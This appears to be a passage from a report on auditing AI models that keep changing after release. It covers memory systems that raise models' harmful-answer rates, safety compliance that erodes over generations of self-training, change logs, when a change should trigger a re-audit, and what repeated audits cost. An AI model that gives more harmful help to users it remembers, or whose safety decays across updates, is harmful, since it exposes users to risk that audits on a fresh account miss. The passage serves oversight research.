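A model's memories of its users can make it safer for some than for others. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested five models with five memory systems, using invented users with harmless conversation histories. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of harmful requests without memories and 24.5% to 29.3% with them. Across all the models, the increase ranged from 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points. When the researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as money worries,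 harmful answers increased mainly for requests on related subjects. An audit using a new account with no history would have missed these increases.

Newer versions of these models may resist the effect better, and the memory systems tested came from researchers and outside developers, so the effect may differ in size with the memory features of today's chatbots. Its direction was consistent enough that auditors should test models both with realistic memories and without any.

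### Is a frozen model always the easier case?

It is tempting to treat the difficulty of auditing a frozen model as a minimum, which learning can only increase. For a claim about every future state, that is correct. If *s*₀ is the model at release and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are its later states, the claim that a property *P* will always hold means

$$P(s_0) \text{ and } P(s_1) \text{ and } P(s_2) \text{ and } \dots$$

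The first state is a frozen model, so an auditor who can't establish *P*(*s*₀) can't establish the whole claim. The claim may be easier to refute than one about a frozen model, because a failure in any state refutes it.

The argument doesn't apply to every claim. For example, "The error rate will be below 1% by December" can be true even if the model's first state doesn't meet that threshold. The argument also depends on the auditor having the same access to both models, which may not be the case. One company might log every update to its adapting model, keep every version and let auditors test them, while another offers a frozen model only through a service that keeps changing.

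With 1,000 saved versions, an auditor who finds a new bias could locate the update that introduced it in about ten tests. The auditor would test the middle version and repeatedly halve the range, which works only if the bias persisted once it appeared. The company could then restore the version before that update. Users of the closed frozen model might be unable to tell whether anything had changed, let alone restore an earlier version.

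Limits on updates can also let one audit cover many states of a model. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025) calculate a region of possible weights within which the model provably meets a stated specification. If training moves the weights outside the region, their program moves them back in. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the developer uses, but only for a specification precise enough to check mathematically, and a requirement such as "treats applicants fairly" would need a great deal of work to become that precise.

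Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose a method for a company that tells the auditor in advance which class of models it might switch to. The auditor looks for members of that class with the same gap as the current model in positive decisions between groups:

$$\mu(f) = \left|\,P(f(x)=1 \mid \text{group A}) - P(f(x)=1 \mid \text{group B})\,\right|$$

Here *f*(*x*) = 1 means a positive decision, such as "shortlist". A proof shows that this is possible for any finite class, given enough samples, but not for every infinite one. The method preserves whatever gap it starts with, so a biased model could have equally biased successors. The auditor still has to decide whether the first gap was acceptable.

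### Which changes should trigger a new audit?

Repeating the full audit after every change would be wasteful, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. European Commission guidelines use a threshold of one-third of the original training compute to help decide when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. Learning from the 8,000 consultations that weakened the clinical assistant's refusals would have used a tiny fraction of that amount.

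*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 techniques by what they change, why, with what data, for how long, in how much of the model, and in which type of model. How long the change lasts is the most useful of these for deciding when to audit. The paper leaves the legal consequences to regulators, so the last column below is one way to apply its categories.

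| How the change lasts | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent and scheduled | Monthly retraining | Agree on tests and limits beforehand, and run the tests at each update |
| Permanent and unplanned | An emergency patch | Repeat the audit for every claim it could affect |
| Cumulative, within a fixed list of tasks | Adding ten job types one at a time | Test each addition and recheck the earlier ones |
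| Cumulative, with no limit | Continual weight updates from use | Monitor constantly and repeat the full audit at intervals |
| Saved outside the weights | A new system prompt or document collection | Test the whole service when the saved version changes |
| Temporary | Examples in one conversation | Check that the service discards them afterwards |

Long-term memory is stored outside the weights but can grow without limit, so it needs monitoring as well as version records. The checks a change needs also depend on its purpose. Retraining a screening model to keep up with new job titles might need only the agreed tests, but using the model to rank employees for redundancy would need a new audit even if its weights stayed the same.

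Auditing a model that keeps learning depends on precise records of each change. Afdideh and colleagues give the example of a medical system whose change log says only that the developer fine-tuned it on recent hospital data and added new guidelines. They contrast this with a fuller entry that lists a small set of added weights and a separate update to the document collection. With the fuller entry, an auditor could test each change separately and ask the developer to reverse one without the other.

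New versions should also face comparison with the version that passed the audit, as well as with their immediate predecessor. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates what would happen if compliance with safety rules fell by 1% in each generation, a drop too small for most tests to notice. After 50 generations, it would be

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

of its original level, a loss of about 40%. Real declines are less regular. Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps during 200 steps of self-training and found a gradual fall in safety, while the agents in Zhao and colleagues' household tests deteriorated mostly at the start.

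Developers could run many of these checks themselves, but common tools don't run them automatically. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 software frameworks for training models with rewards. It credited 13 with some way to check a new version's abilities and none with a way to check for new risks, though developers can add separate safety tests.

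### What repeated audits cost

One of Facchini's audits of a single model on a single task took 5,400 calls. Repeating it every week for a year would take

$$5{,}400 \times 52 = 280{,}800 \text{ calls}$$

Repeating it for each of the 1,750 or so versions Composer could have in a year would take about 9.5 million. Testing 100 different user histories every week would take 28 million, still for one task.

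Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each weekly audit has a 5% chance of reporting a change that didn't happen, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A stricter threshold of about 0.1% per week would lower that to 5%, but each audit would then need more calls to detect the same real change.

It is cheaper to check often for any change and run the full audit only after finding one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a check that requests a single token and compares its log-probabilities over time. Running this check hourly at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods, and the check detected small changes at least as well. The researchers monitored 189 hosted models for over four months and found up to 2.2 changes per model per year, depending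 on the provider. At that rate, an initial audit and two repeats would take 16,200 calls, about 6% of the calls needed for a year of weekly audits.

The saving depends on the model changing rarely. With a new version every five hours, the check would flag a change almost every time. It also needs log-probabilities, which many newer services don't return, and it doesn't show whether a change affected the audited property. A check run from the auditor's own account also wouldn't detect what the service has stored about anyone else.
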